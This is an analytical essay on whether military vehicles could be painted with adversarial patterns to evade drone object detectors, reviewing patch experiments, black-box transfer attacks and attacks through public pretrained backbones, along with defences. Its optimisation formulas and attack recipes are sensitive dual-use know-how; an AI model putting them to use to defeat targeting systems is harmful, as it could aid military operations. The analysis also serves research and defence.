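An earlier experiment in Australia had gone better for the attacker. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with patches designed specifically to hide cars. For each patch P, they minimised

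L(P) = S(P) + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P)

S is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the patch uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, rises when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which discourages fine speckle. The program also varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast during the calculation. It kept the size close to that of the printed patch in the real scene, a match the RAND patches had lacked.

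The team printed patches of 119 by 84 centimetres for car roofs and strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the cars. They filmed a side street from a balcony 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the point, about 30 metres, where the effect on the Jeep disappeared.

On the side street, roof patches cut the cars' average objectness scores by 66% to 80%, even while the cars were moving. In the car park, the reductions varied far more, from 79% for a blue car to 49% for a grey one and only 25% for a white one. If the white car started at 0.9, it would still average about 0.68, above the usual threshold of 0.5. So the patches could hide some cars, but not every car reliably.

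Du and colleagues had the detector's weights, and they designed the patches using 780 photographs of that street and 500 of that car park, with the car-park photographs taken from the same height as the later test. This gave them a large advantage over a truck driver in a war, who has no pictures from the enemy drone in advance.

The outdoor tests also didn't include random patterns, which would have shown how much of the effect came from just covering part of the roof. On a computer, random roof patches cut scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Covering part of the roof may therefore explain all of the white car's 25% reduction. The larger reductions are harder to explain this way, especially the 80% in the street.

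Digital tests also ranked the two patch designs in the wrong order, so an army relying on them alone would have chosen the design that worked less well outdoors. On a computer, the strips around the car reduced scores by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. On a real street in sunlight, the strips reduced scores by 57% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, while the roof patches reduced them by 75% and 72%.

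*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital tests, but its outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so it doesn't count as a second outdoor success. The digital tests are still useful because they compare calculated patches with random patterns. The detector's mean average precision was 56% on unpatched images, 20% with a random roof patch and 6% with a calculated one. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof, though calculating the pattern added to it.

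### Aircraft, model cars and projectors

Large aircraft have more room for adversarial patches than cars do, and are hard for armies to cover with nets. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), a TNO study with contributors from the Dutch defence ministry, tested patches placed on aeroplanes in satellite images. Patches one-tenth the width and height of the box around the plane cut the detector's average precision to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for random noise of the same size. For an aircraft in a 40-metre box, the patch would be 4 metres across, which a ground crew could lay out by hand.

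The pattern worked much less well beside the plane than on top of it, and a less colourful version, which would draw less human attention, lost most of its effect. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to work about as well as the digital one, but they had not tested this on a real aircraft. TNO's later work on tanks and armoured carriers used real video, but again added the pattern digitally.

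A roof patch does little against a drone that approaches from the side, so other researchers calculate a pattern for the whole surface of a vehicle. They wrap it around a 3D model, render the vehicle from many directions and adjust the pattern until it works from most of them. In 2021 Du and colleagues noted that earlier work of this kind had been tested only in simulators and on toy cars.

Much of the recent work has stayed close to laboratory conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns in a driving simulator, with camera positions all around the vehicle and at angles from level with it to 60 degrees above. The researchers then printed the patterns on 1:24 scale model cars and photographed them. A model that size two metres away fills as much of the picture as a real car 48 metres away, but the test leaves out mud,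 haze and drone vibration.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected its pictures instead of printing them, and for one of its two image sets it used small 3D-printed scenes as the surface. The detector missed every vehicle. However, the test used so few images that the researchers considered the usual measure, average precision, unreliable and reported only the success rate. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that its camouflage fooled detectors under uncontrolled physical conditions. It also found that attacks weaken in side views, partly because more of the bare vehicle is visible. A crew could paint those surfaces too, but not the windows.

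Colour is another obstacle. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in high-quality 3D printing and had to allow for them in the calculation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) points out that many adversarial patterns rely on colours that are hard to make with real pigments and textiles. Its method uses a fixed palette and adjusts only the shapes, producing splinter patterns that look like ordinary woodland or desert camouflage and still make people harder to detect. An army could produce such patterns with the paints and fabrics it already has, although limiting the colours gives the calculation fewer options.

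Together, these tests give reason to expect that a well-designed pattern can affect a detector outdoors. But the best direct evidence from full-size vehicles comes from three cars with paper patterns on them, filmed from no higher than 60 metres, and the attackers had complete knowledge of the detector.

### How large would the pattern have to be?

The Jeep trial failed over scale, and simple geometry shows how much scale matters. A camera with a view angle θ, pointed squarely at something R metres away, takes in a strip 2R tan(θ/2) metres wide. It spreads that strip over N pixels, so

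metres per pixel = 2R tan(θ/2) / N

Suppose a drone is 300 metres from a truck and its camera has a 60-degree lens and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. These values are assumed, and real drone cameras vary. The image would cover a strip of ground 346 metres wide, with each pixel covering 18 centimetres. The roof of a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide would span about 44 by 14 pixels. Details much smaller than 18 centimetres would blur together, so a useful pattern would consist of fairly large blocks, which soldiers could paint with a roller.

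The detector may get even less detail than the camera captures. The one van Lier and colleagues trained takes images 800 pixels wide. If software shrinks the drone's picture to that width, the truck spans only about 18 pixels.

With the same lens, the numbers in this table change quickly with distance. The last column gives the real size of a pattern that appears 160 pixels wide, the same width as the smaller patches in the Jeep trial.

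| Distance | One pixel covers | An 8-metre truck spans | A 160-pixel pattern measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.8 cm | 443 pixels | 2.9 m |
| 100 m | 6 cm | 133 pixels | 9.6 m |
| 300 m | 18 cm | 44 pixels | 29 m |
| 1,000 m | 60 cm | 13 pixels | 96 m |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patches would plausibly have to be at least the size of football fields, too big for any vehicle to carry. They were considering an aircraft 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away, not a small drone above a road. Their estimate is consistent with the resolution of their satellite images, 30 centimetres per pixel. At that scale, the smaller patch would be 48 metres across, about the width of an American football field, and the larger one 96 metres, slightly more than the distance between the goal lines.

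That conclusion holds only if the pattern needs at least 160 pixels, and other experiments suggest that it can work with far fewer. In the aerial images used to train the car detector in the Australian test, each pixel is about 15 centimetres across, according to Hartnett and colleagues. If the team's own footage reached the detector at a similar scale, the whole roof patch covered only about 8 by 6 pixels, and it still worked on most of the cars. The small aircraft patch also covered only a tenth of the width of its target's box. A pattern's size relative to the vehicle probably matters more than its absolute size.

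The football-field claim looks reasonable for a patch like those in the Jeep trial when seen from a distant surveillance aircraft, but it doesn't apply to a drone a hundred metres up. From that height, the camera can clearly see a pattern small enough to fit on a truck's roof.

A pattern meant to protect a truck from a drone that hunts for trucks would have to keep working as the drone approached, or at least until it turned away. At a kilometre, the average combat range in the CSIS study, the truck would span only 13 pixels with a 60-degree lens, so a drone searching from that distance probably uses a narrower view. With a 10-degree lens, the truck would span 88 pixels at a kilometre and 880 at 100 metres.

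Suppose the paint hides the truck from a kilometre away down to 400 metres, but no closer. A drone flying straight at the truck at 100 kilometres an hour covers those 600 metres in about 22 seconds, so the paint gives the crew that much extra time. But if the drone passes without coming closer than 400 metres, the paint hides the truck completely.

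## What can an attacker achieve without access to the enemy's model?

The researchers who made cars harder to detect in Australia had the detector's weights, but an army usually lacks the weights of the software in its enemy's drones. It can try to learn from the target model's outputs, or it can design a pattern using other models and hope it also works on the target.

### Learning from the target's answers

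In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues studied three kinds of limited access. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees the model's score for every label but can send only a limited number of images, because queries take time or money. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few labels. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the top labels without any scores.

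If the model returns a score for every label, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. A program makes two copies of the picture, adds faint random noise to one, subtracts the same noise from the other, and sends both to the model. If the label the attacker wants scores higher on the first copy, adding the noise moves the picture in a useful direction. After about 50 queries, the program averages the results, changes the picture slightly and starts again.

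When the attacker sees only the top labels and their scores, the program starts from a picture that already gets the wanted label, such as a photograph of a dog. It gradually changes this into the picture the attacker wants the model to misread, while keeping "dog" among the labels the model returns. If the model returns labels without scores, the program tests many copies of each version with different random noise and uses how consistently the model still returns "dog" as a substitute for a score.

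| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

These figures come from attacks on a standard photograph classifier, in which the attacker had to make it give each picture a randomly chosen wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label has an easier task. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service and got it to label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

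Newer methods often need far fewer queries, but they still depend on the target model's outputs. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) needs the detector's scores to choose a patch's position, size and texture within a fixed number of queries. A version of the attack in *IAP* (2025) first designs a patch on a surrogate model, then refines it with up to 12,000 queries to the target.

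A truck crew can't work this way. Even if it could read the drone's scores and needed only 1,000 queries, it would have to repaint the truck with a new version of the pattern for each one. At one repainting an hour, day and night, that would take about six weeks, and 2.7 million queries would take about 300 years.

The crew couldn't hold the rest of the scene still either. In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the trial noise was typically 50 times smaller than the largest change they allowed to a pixel. Outdoors, a passing cloud would alter the score more than that. And in reality the crew has only hits and misses to go by, which also depend on the pilot, the jamming and luck. (An army that captures a working drone can query it in a workshop, which is a very different situation.)

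### Designing a pattern on other models

The army's remaining option is transfer, which begins with collecting pictures that resemble the enemy's training data. It can film its own trucks from its own drones and add public collections of aerial photographs. The pictures' resolution matters. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches trained on low-resolution pictures usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. The army also has to guess the enemy's labels, because a detector may have a single label for all vehicles or a separate one for each type of truck.

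It then trains or downloads several surrogates. A pattern designed on only one tends to exploit that model's peculiarities and fail elsewhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, choose surrogates by comparing their gradients. For models a and b, they calculate

S(a, b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖)

where gₐ and g_b are the two gradients for the same picture. S is 1 if the same changes would fool both models and −1 if the changes that fool one would help the other. Two surrogates with an S close to 1 are nearly redundant. If S is strongly negative, no pattern can easily fool both. Liu and colleagues therefore look for models that differ, but not too much. Size seems to matter too: Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that patches designed on larger models transferred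 better than those designed on smaller ones.

The next step is to calculate one pattern against all the surrogates at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, look for the patch p that minimises

α₁L₁(x, p) + α₂L₂(x, p) + … + α_M L_M(x, p)

Each L corresponds to one of the M surrogates and is low when that surrogate fails to detect the patched object in picture x. The α values set how much each surrogate counts, and the program adjusts them as it runs so that no single model dominates. The program also has to use expectation over transformation so that the pattern still works outdoors.

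A change that makes a target harder for one surrogate to detect can make it easier for another. Suppose darkening one part of a truck's roof lowers the first model's score by 0.3 but raises the second model's by 0.2. With equal weights, the program darkens it anyway, and the second model gets better at finding the truck. Liu and colleagues point out that such conflicts weaken an attack more on a painted surface than in a digital image, because the attacker has less to adjust. Their method modifies conflicting gradients before adding them, so that they cancel out less.

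Finally, the army can test the pattern on a few models it kept out of the calculation. This is the closest it can get to a trial against the enemy's model. It then paints the trucks and sends them out without knowing whether the pattern works, and it may not find out afterwards.

An attacker could save time by copying a pattern from someone else's research, but that is unlikely to be enough. In a 2025 master's thesis from Turin, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta tested published patches on newer models that detect drones. The patches had little effect, and Quaranta turned to white-box attacks.

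### How much is inside knowledge worth?

Zhang and colleagues tested which secrets matter most. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights had to train a surrogate model.

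| What the attacker has | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 63 | 10% |
| Network design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model did only ten percentage points better than one with none. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the black-box attack left the model little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues then blurred the surrogate model's training images to imitate an attacker with a different camera, and the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

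Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy can develop effective attacks without knowing the model, which is an odd result in a study that counts high knowledge requirements among the main obstacles for attackers. They add that building a good surrogate model could still be hard in practice, and they advise the US military to protect its training data and technical details.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment made things easy for the attacker. The attack altered every pixel digitally, which a truck crew cannot do. The target was a small classifier rather than a detector, and when the attacker had to guess the network's design, it guessed a similar network with half as many hidden layers. The researchers caution that results may vary from case to case and recommend repeating the test on real military models.

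They also tested a way to limit how long stolen knowledge of a model stays useful. The defender splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each and switches models if one leaks. But each model then learns from only a third of the data. Under the black-box attack, which requires no stolen knowledge, these models scored only 10–12%, compared with 18% for the model trained on everything, so the precaution made the defender more vulnerable to that attack.

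### When the attacker guesses the data and labels wrong

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker closer to an army's position. The attacker can't see the target model's outputs and has only one chance, because a failed attack may alert the defender. The attacker also doesn't know which images the target was trained on or exactly which labels it uses. However, the attacker's surrogate model could have the same network design as the target, and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, which is a large change.

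They trained pairs of models on several picture collections and varied how many classes and how many training pictures the two had in common. Raff and colleagues later summed up the results as a success rate of 33% or lower, compared with 100% for a white-box attack. (Edward Raff worked on both papers.)

That comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Richards and colleagues measured success by how many percentage points the target's accuracy fell, so a model that starts at 70% can't lose more than 70 points. One combination in their tests also produced a 35-point drop. But the RAND team measured losses in the same unit, and its black-box attack lowered the target's accuracy by 55 points. An attacker should expect a considerably smaller drop against a target with different data and labels.

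Success was also hard to predict. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, attacks did better on average when the two models had fewer classes in common. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the models shared no training pictures than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues couldn't explain these patterns. But on both 100-class collections, results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes.

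For an army that has only one chance, this unpredictability may be worse than a low average success rate. Richards and colleagues offer a partial remedy. At each step, their program ignores a random selection of the surrogate's labels and averages the result over 100 such selections, so the attack can't depend on any one label. With this change, the number of shared classes made almost no difference, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared training pictures. An attacker can then run a test with no shared pictures and few shared classes, and treat the result as a reasonable lower bound on the attack's success.

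### Recent results on detectors

The experiments described so far used classifiers. Recent evidence on detectors is better for the attacker than the results of Richards and colleagues might suggest, at least in digital tests. Zhu and colleagues designed patches on two of three standard detectors at a time, keeping the third as an unseen target. The table compares each patch with a plain grey one to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object.

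| Unseen target | Surrogates | Mean average precision, grey patch | Mean average precision, calculated patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 56.9% | 32.1% |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN and SSD | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 and SSD | 47.0% | 33.9% |

The calculated patches lowered the unseen detectors' scores by 13 to 31 points. That is a large drop, but the detectors still found many objects, and a truck has to stay hidden in nearly every frame. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches in real scenes but give no success rates for those tests.

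The splinter camouflage in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* transferred well from one YOLO detector to others. The researchers calculated it on one version of YOLOv10 and tested it on models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Compared with random splinter patterns in the same colours, it cut average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.37 on average, with drops from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the model. All of these detectors were trained on the same public photo collection, which probably helped the camouflage transfer. When the researchers swapped patterns between two picture collections, the drop was only 0.04 to 0.08. The swap also changed how the pattern sat on the person, so the new pictures may not explain all of the difference.

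*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, reports tests with camouflage projected onto model cars and digital tests on aerial photographs from New Zealand. In the digital tests, camouflage designed using Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv5's average precision from 97.4% to 32.3% and YOLOv8's from 95.4% to 19.3%, although neither YOLO model was used in the design.

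There are two reasons to discount this result. First, an image generator redrew each car separately to suit its photograph, whereas a real truck keeps the same paint wherever it goes. Second, the camouflage imitated the car's surroundings or something common in the scene, such as trees in a car park. It also fooled general-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures, reducing their accuracy at telling whether a vehicle was present from 96.3% to about 11%. This suggests that much of the transfer came from ordinary camouflage, which hides a car from any observer. That would still be useful to a crew, but less of the effect would come from the adversarial calculation.

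The attacker's goal also matters. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes camouflage meant to make a driving system misjudge where another car is. When the researchers tried it on a different detector, the best result in the final frame was a shift of 13 centimetres. Patches made for classifiers also transfer poorly to detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision only from 36.9% to 33.6%. With added image noise, it fell to 20.9%.

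The largest study of transfer, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), concerns a different task, spotting faked pictures. It tested 60 detectors against one another, for 3,540 pairings per attack. Success depended heavily on which surrogate the attacker used, and was higher when the surrogate and target shared a backbone or training data. A detector that resisted attacks from one surrogate, or from most surrogates on average, could still be vulnerable to another. The researchers conclude that keeping a model's details secret doesn't make it robust.

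Defenders should take that conclusion seriously, because an enemy needs only one well-matched surrogate to do harm. It is less useful to attackers, because the researchers could identify the best surrogate for each target only by seeing the results. An army that can't see how the target model responds has to choose its surrogates beforehand.

### Is it worth painting the truck anyway?

An attack can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose drones hit 50% of unpainted trucks on a road. Painting a truck with a pattern that works cuts this to 20%, while a pattern that fails raises it to 60% because it makes the truck more conspicuous. Raff and colleagues similarly point out that a printed sticker worn on a hat to defeat face recognition signals to anyone who notices it that the wearer has something to hide.

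If p is the chance that the pattern works, the expected share of painted trucks that drones hit is

0.20p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 − 0.40p

In this example, painting the trucks reduces the expected number of hits only if the pattern has more than a 25% chance of working. With a 40% chance, the expected share of trucks hit is 44%, compared with 50% without the paint, or six fewer hits per hundred trucks.

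The threshold depends mostly on how much harm a failed pattern does. If a failed pattern raised the rate to 80%, the chance of success would have to exceed 50%. If the pattern looked like ordinary camouflage and did no harm when it failed, any chance of success would be enough, ignoring the cost of the paint. That is a good reason to use splinter patterns in ordinary army colours, even if a garish pattern would affect the software more.

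When the enemy uses many different systems, p also depends on which drone arrives. Suppose the pattern reliably fools detectors from one family and no others, and 30% of the drones on that road use that family. The expected share of hits is then 48%, which is barely better than if the trucks were unpainted.

Using one pattern on every truck is also riskier than the average suggests. If all the drones run the same software and p is 40%, an army with 100 trucks can expect to lose either about 20 or about 60. Giving trucks different patterns makes a loss near the average of 44 more likely, unless the patterns all fail for the same reason, which might well happen if they were designed on the same surrogates.

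The hardest number to estimate is p. The army can get a rough figure by testing the paint pattern on models it didn't use in the design, but the enemy's detector may be less like the surrogates than those models are. Richards and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker has to plan for the lower end of the likely range. If the army's estimates run from 10% to 60%, painting looks worthwhile at the midpoint of 35%, where drones would hit 46% of painted trucks. At 10%, they would hit 56%, and a cautious commander would leave the trucks as they are.

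## Do open-source models and captured drones supply the missing knowledge?

An army that uses surrogate models to design its paint is guessing at what runs in the enemy's drones. It may not have to guess at everything, because the enemy's engineers may have started from a publicly available model, and soldiers can recover some of the drones that come down.

### How a public model becomes a private detector

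Training a vision model from scratch takes many pictures and a lot of computing time, so engineers commonly start with a pretrained backbone, the part of a model that turns an image into features (a list of numbers describing what the image contains). They add a small "head" that turns the features into an answer, such as a box and a label, and then fine-tune the model by training it on their own pictures. Some engineers freeze the backbone and train only the head, while others adjust every weight (full fine-tuning). LoRA and AdaptFormer are lighter methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra parts beside them.

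If E is the backbone and F is the head, the model's answer to a picture x is F(E(x)). An attacker who has downloaded E but has never seen F can still look for a small change δ that maximises

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

This pushes the altered picture's features as far as possible from the original's, in the hope that any head will give a wrong answer.

Suppose two armies' detectors share a backbone that describes a truck with two features, 2 and 3. Each army's head turns those features into a score, and a score above zero means "truck". The first head adds the features and subtracts 3, which gives 2. The second doubles the first feature, halves the second, adds the results and subtracts 2, which gives 3.5. An attacker who has seen neither head finds a change that pushes both features down to 0.5. The scores fall to −2 and −0.75, and both detectors miss the truck. Now suppose both armies had fine-tuned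 the backbone, so that the same change lowers the features only to 1.2 and 1.5. The scores are then −0.3 and 1.15, so only the first detector misses the truck.

How much of a weakness survives fine-tuning therefore depends on how much the backbone's weights change. *Renofeation* (2020) compared fine-tuned models with the public models they came from, and found that the attack succeeded less often the further a model's weights had moved. Models retrained from scratch resisted it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) similarly found that adversarial examples transfer better from a public model to its fine-tuned version than between two models trained independently. Engineers still have a good reason to fine-tune, because *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that fine-tuned models usually recognised ordinary pictures better than models trained only on the new task,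 although they were also easier to fool.

### How much damage survives fine-tuning?

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test. The researchers took three public backbones, all vision transformers, that had been trained in different ways. AugReg learned from labelled pictures, DINO learned to group similar pictures without labels, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. The researchers fine-tuned each one for ten tasks, including recognising cars, aircraft, food and house numbers. They then used only the public backbone to calculate faint changes to pictures, of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

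The table compares their attack with PAP (pre-trained adversarial perturbations), an earlier method by Ban and Dong that applies the same pattern to every picture.

| Public backbone | New attack, full fine-tuning | New attack, LoRA | PAP, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 23.0% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.7% |

These success rates are somewhat inflated, because they count every picture the model labelled wrongly, including those it would have got wrong without an attack, but full fine-tuning clearly left most of the weakness in place. The PAP column also shows that knowing the backbone's design isn't always enough. PAP attacks the early layers, which works well on MAE. Zheng and colleagues found that DINO is most vulnerable in its middle layers and AugReg in its last ones, so their program looks for the weakest layers before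 it attacks.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a detector built on MAE, and it held up better than the classifiers. Its mean average precision fell from 51.5 to 35.6. The attack altered only a square region in the upper-left corner of each picture, which may partly explain why the detector kept more than two-thirds of its score. A model that outlines objects, built on the same backbone, fell much further, from 48.1 to 15.5 on the usual measure of overlap.

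Segment Anything, a public model from Meta that outlines whatever object a user points to, has been a popular target because so many specialised models are built from it. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) used only the public version to attack three of these models. One outlines organs in CT scans. Its Dice score, which measures how well its outlines overlap the correct ones, fell from 81.9 to 5.2 out of 100.

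Another of the three finds camouflaged objects, the task in these experiments closest to spotting a hidden truck. Its score for matching the object's true shape fell from 0.88 to 0.36 on the largest set of pictures.

Their method accounts for the attacker not knowing how the model was fine-tuned. At each step, the program adds random noise to the gradient as it passes through the backbone's layers, to imitate unknown changes to the weights, and keeps changes to the image that still work. This resembles expectation over transformation, but varies the model instead of the view. The noise made a large difference on CT scans, where a standard attack without it left the model with a Dice score of 40.8. It made almost no difference on camouflaged objects, where the standard attack already cut the score to 0.37. Xia and colleagues explain that those images and the task are close to what Segment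 Anything was originally trained on.

The results are less surprising because neither of those two descendants had gone through full fine-tuning of the backbone. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, included fully fine-tuned descendants. Their attack needed only the public backbone and 40 pictures from Segment Anything's training data, and they report that it did up to 12.7% better than the best earlier methods.

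### One coat of paint for every frame

Most of these attacks would be hard for a truck crew to use because the program calculates a new change for each picture after the camera has taken it, while a coat of paint has to work in every frame.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, measured how much this matters. Their attack is more ambitious than the others because it makes the model give a particular wrong answer. The attacker picks a "threat image", such as a photograph of a sheep, and alters other pictures until the backbone gives them nearly the same features as the sheep. Any head built on that backbone should then label them all "sheep". In principle, an army could use the same trick to pass off a military truck as a civilian one.

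The attack worked more than 99% of the time on three collections of small pictures when it changed each picture separately. Its average success rate fell to 76%, 35% and 9% when it applied the same change to every picture. That change still covered the whole picture, whereas paint on a truck would cover only part of it.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer is more likely to succeed. PAP's fixed pattern damaged the MAE-based detector almost exactly as much as the attack tailored to each picture (35.7 against 35.6). Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) designed a patch in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. They noticed that some altered pictures fooled the public backbone but not the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning had moved the boundaries between classes. Their program therefore pushes the features far from the original class, mainly by changing fine texture.

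The patches were tested on 14 public backbones and four tasks, including traffic sign recognition. A patch that filled 3% of the picture, always in the bottom right-hand corner, succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The pattern on the patch mattered more than the fact that it covered part of the picture. In a comparison on six of the backbones, the new patches succeeded about 88% of the time, while patches made by an older method succeeded about 53% of the time.

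This is the backbone experiment most relevant to painting a real truck, but its conditions were still far from that case. The researchers added the patches to the pictures digitally and attacked systems that classify or look up a whole picture. A square patch covering 3% of a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel drone picture would be about 249 pixels wide. With the 60-degree lens assumed earlier, it would have to be 45 metres across to fill that much of the view from 300 metres away. A smaller patch might be enough against a detector, which judges each part of the scene more locally, but distance also blurs the fine texture on which this method relies.

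### What makes the attack weaker?

Heavier fine-tuning sometimes makes a model harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues' attack on DINO succeeded 90% of the time against a house-number reader tuned with AdaptFormer, 78% against one tuned with LoRA, and only 37% against one that was fully fine-tuned. But full fine-tuning made little difference on most of their other tasks. Lei and colleagues also fully fine-tuned six backbones, and their attack still worked 84% to 100% of the time. They suggest that a backbone trained on a large dataset has little left to learn, so its weights barely change.

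Keeping training pictures private also helps protect a model, as long as the attacker has nothing similar. When Lei and colleagues attacked models that recognise animals, they succeeded 98% of the time with pictures from the same animal collection. The rate was 61% with a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and 89% with another public collection. So an army doesn't need the enemy's own files if it can film similar scenes, and both sides in Ukraine have plenty of footage of trucks.

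Changing the type of sensor should matter more. A heat camera responds to temperature, so a pattern of coloured paint may hardly appear in its picture, whatever backbone the detector uses. Radar responds to shape and material, so Zhang and colleagues had to simulate metal reflectors on the vehicles to disturb a detector that reads radar images. An attacker could still build a pattern for those sensors, and the public backbone might help with the design. The CT-scan results suggest this, because greyscale scans look nothing like ordinary photographs, yet they weakened only the standard attack and not the one designed for unfamiliar fine-tuning. That is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested infrared pictures of vehicles.

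A pattern designed against the exact backbone may still fail if the detector receives images at a different size, much as the patches did in the desert Jeep trial.

Defenders can also scramble the input. Zhang and colleagues shuffled each picture's pixels in a way that would be hard for an enemy to copy, and attacks became much less effective however much the attacker knew. But the shuffling also destroyed patterns the model needed, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 20%. Few commanders would accept that loss in every battle to protect against an attack that may not happen.

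A better option may be a backbone trained to resist attack. In adversarial training, engineers include adversarial examples in the training data with their correct labels. When Zheng and colleagues used a public backbone trained this way, their attack's success rate fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. But Zhou and colleagues found that adversarial training only slightly weakened their faint changes and had no effect on their patches. The two teams used different backbones, but the type of attack probably matters too. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for faint changes across the whole picture, whereas a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. The patch result is therefore more relevant to an army worried about painted trucks.

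### What is in the weapons?

All of this helps an attacker only if the enemy's detector is built on a public backbone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carries a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial processor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, written at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists the Jetson series as typical hardware for running AI models outside the data centre. But identifying the processor doesn't reveal which model the drone uses, because the same board can run YOLO, Faster R-CNN or a network its makers have kept secret.

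Defence researchers' use of public detectors is also well documented, for example in the YOLO studies from TNO and the US Army Research Laboratory. Those were experiments, however, and researchers often choose a public model because they can publish the results. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), a paper by staff of the US Army, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's AI centre, calls transfer especially interesting for government because government models may not be openly available. This leaves open whether those models were developed from public ones.

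The rest is reasonable inference. Raff and colleagues describe networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, as the usual starting point for computer vision, and note that this makes some details of a finished system easy to guess. A company that sells a guidance module for $150 has a strong reason to start with a free pretrained network. A large state programme with its own archive of aerial pictures has less reason to do so, but may have used a public one anyway to save time.

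Even if the inference is right, the attacker still has to pick the correct backbone, and a wrong choice can make the attack much less likely to work. Lei and colleagues designed attacks on four backbones and tried each on eight others that shared its network design and training images but used different training methods. Average success ranged from 56% to 81%, depending on the starting backbone, while success for individual pairs ranged from 4% to more than 99%.

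Invented figures can illustrate the effect on p, the chance that a painted pattern works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the detector in an approaching drone has a public backbone, a 30% chance that the army has guessed which one, and a 50% chance that the pattern then survives both fine-tuning and the weather. Then p is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%, ignoring the chance that the pattern works on some other backbone. That is below the 25% that p had to exceed for painting to be worthwhile in the earlier example, where a failed pattern made trucks more conspicuous.

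### What does a captured drone add?

Recovering a working drone can settle the first two of those guesses, at least for drones of the same type. If its detector does have a public backbone, p for that type rises to 50%. Suppose 30% of the drones over a road are of that type and the rest stay at 9%. The average is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 9%, or about 21%, which is more than double the earlier figure but still below 25%. Ukraine counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems on its side of the front, which suggests that one capture would often cover less than 30% of the drones.

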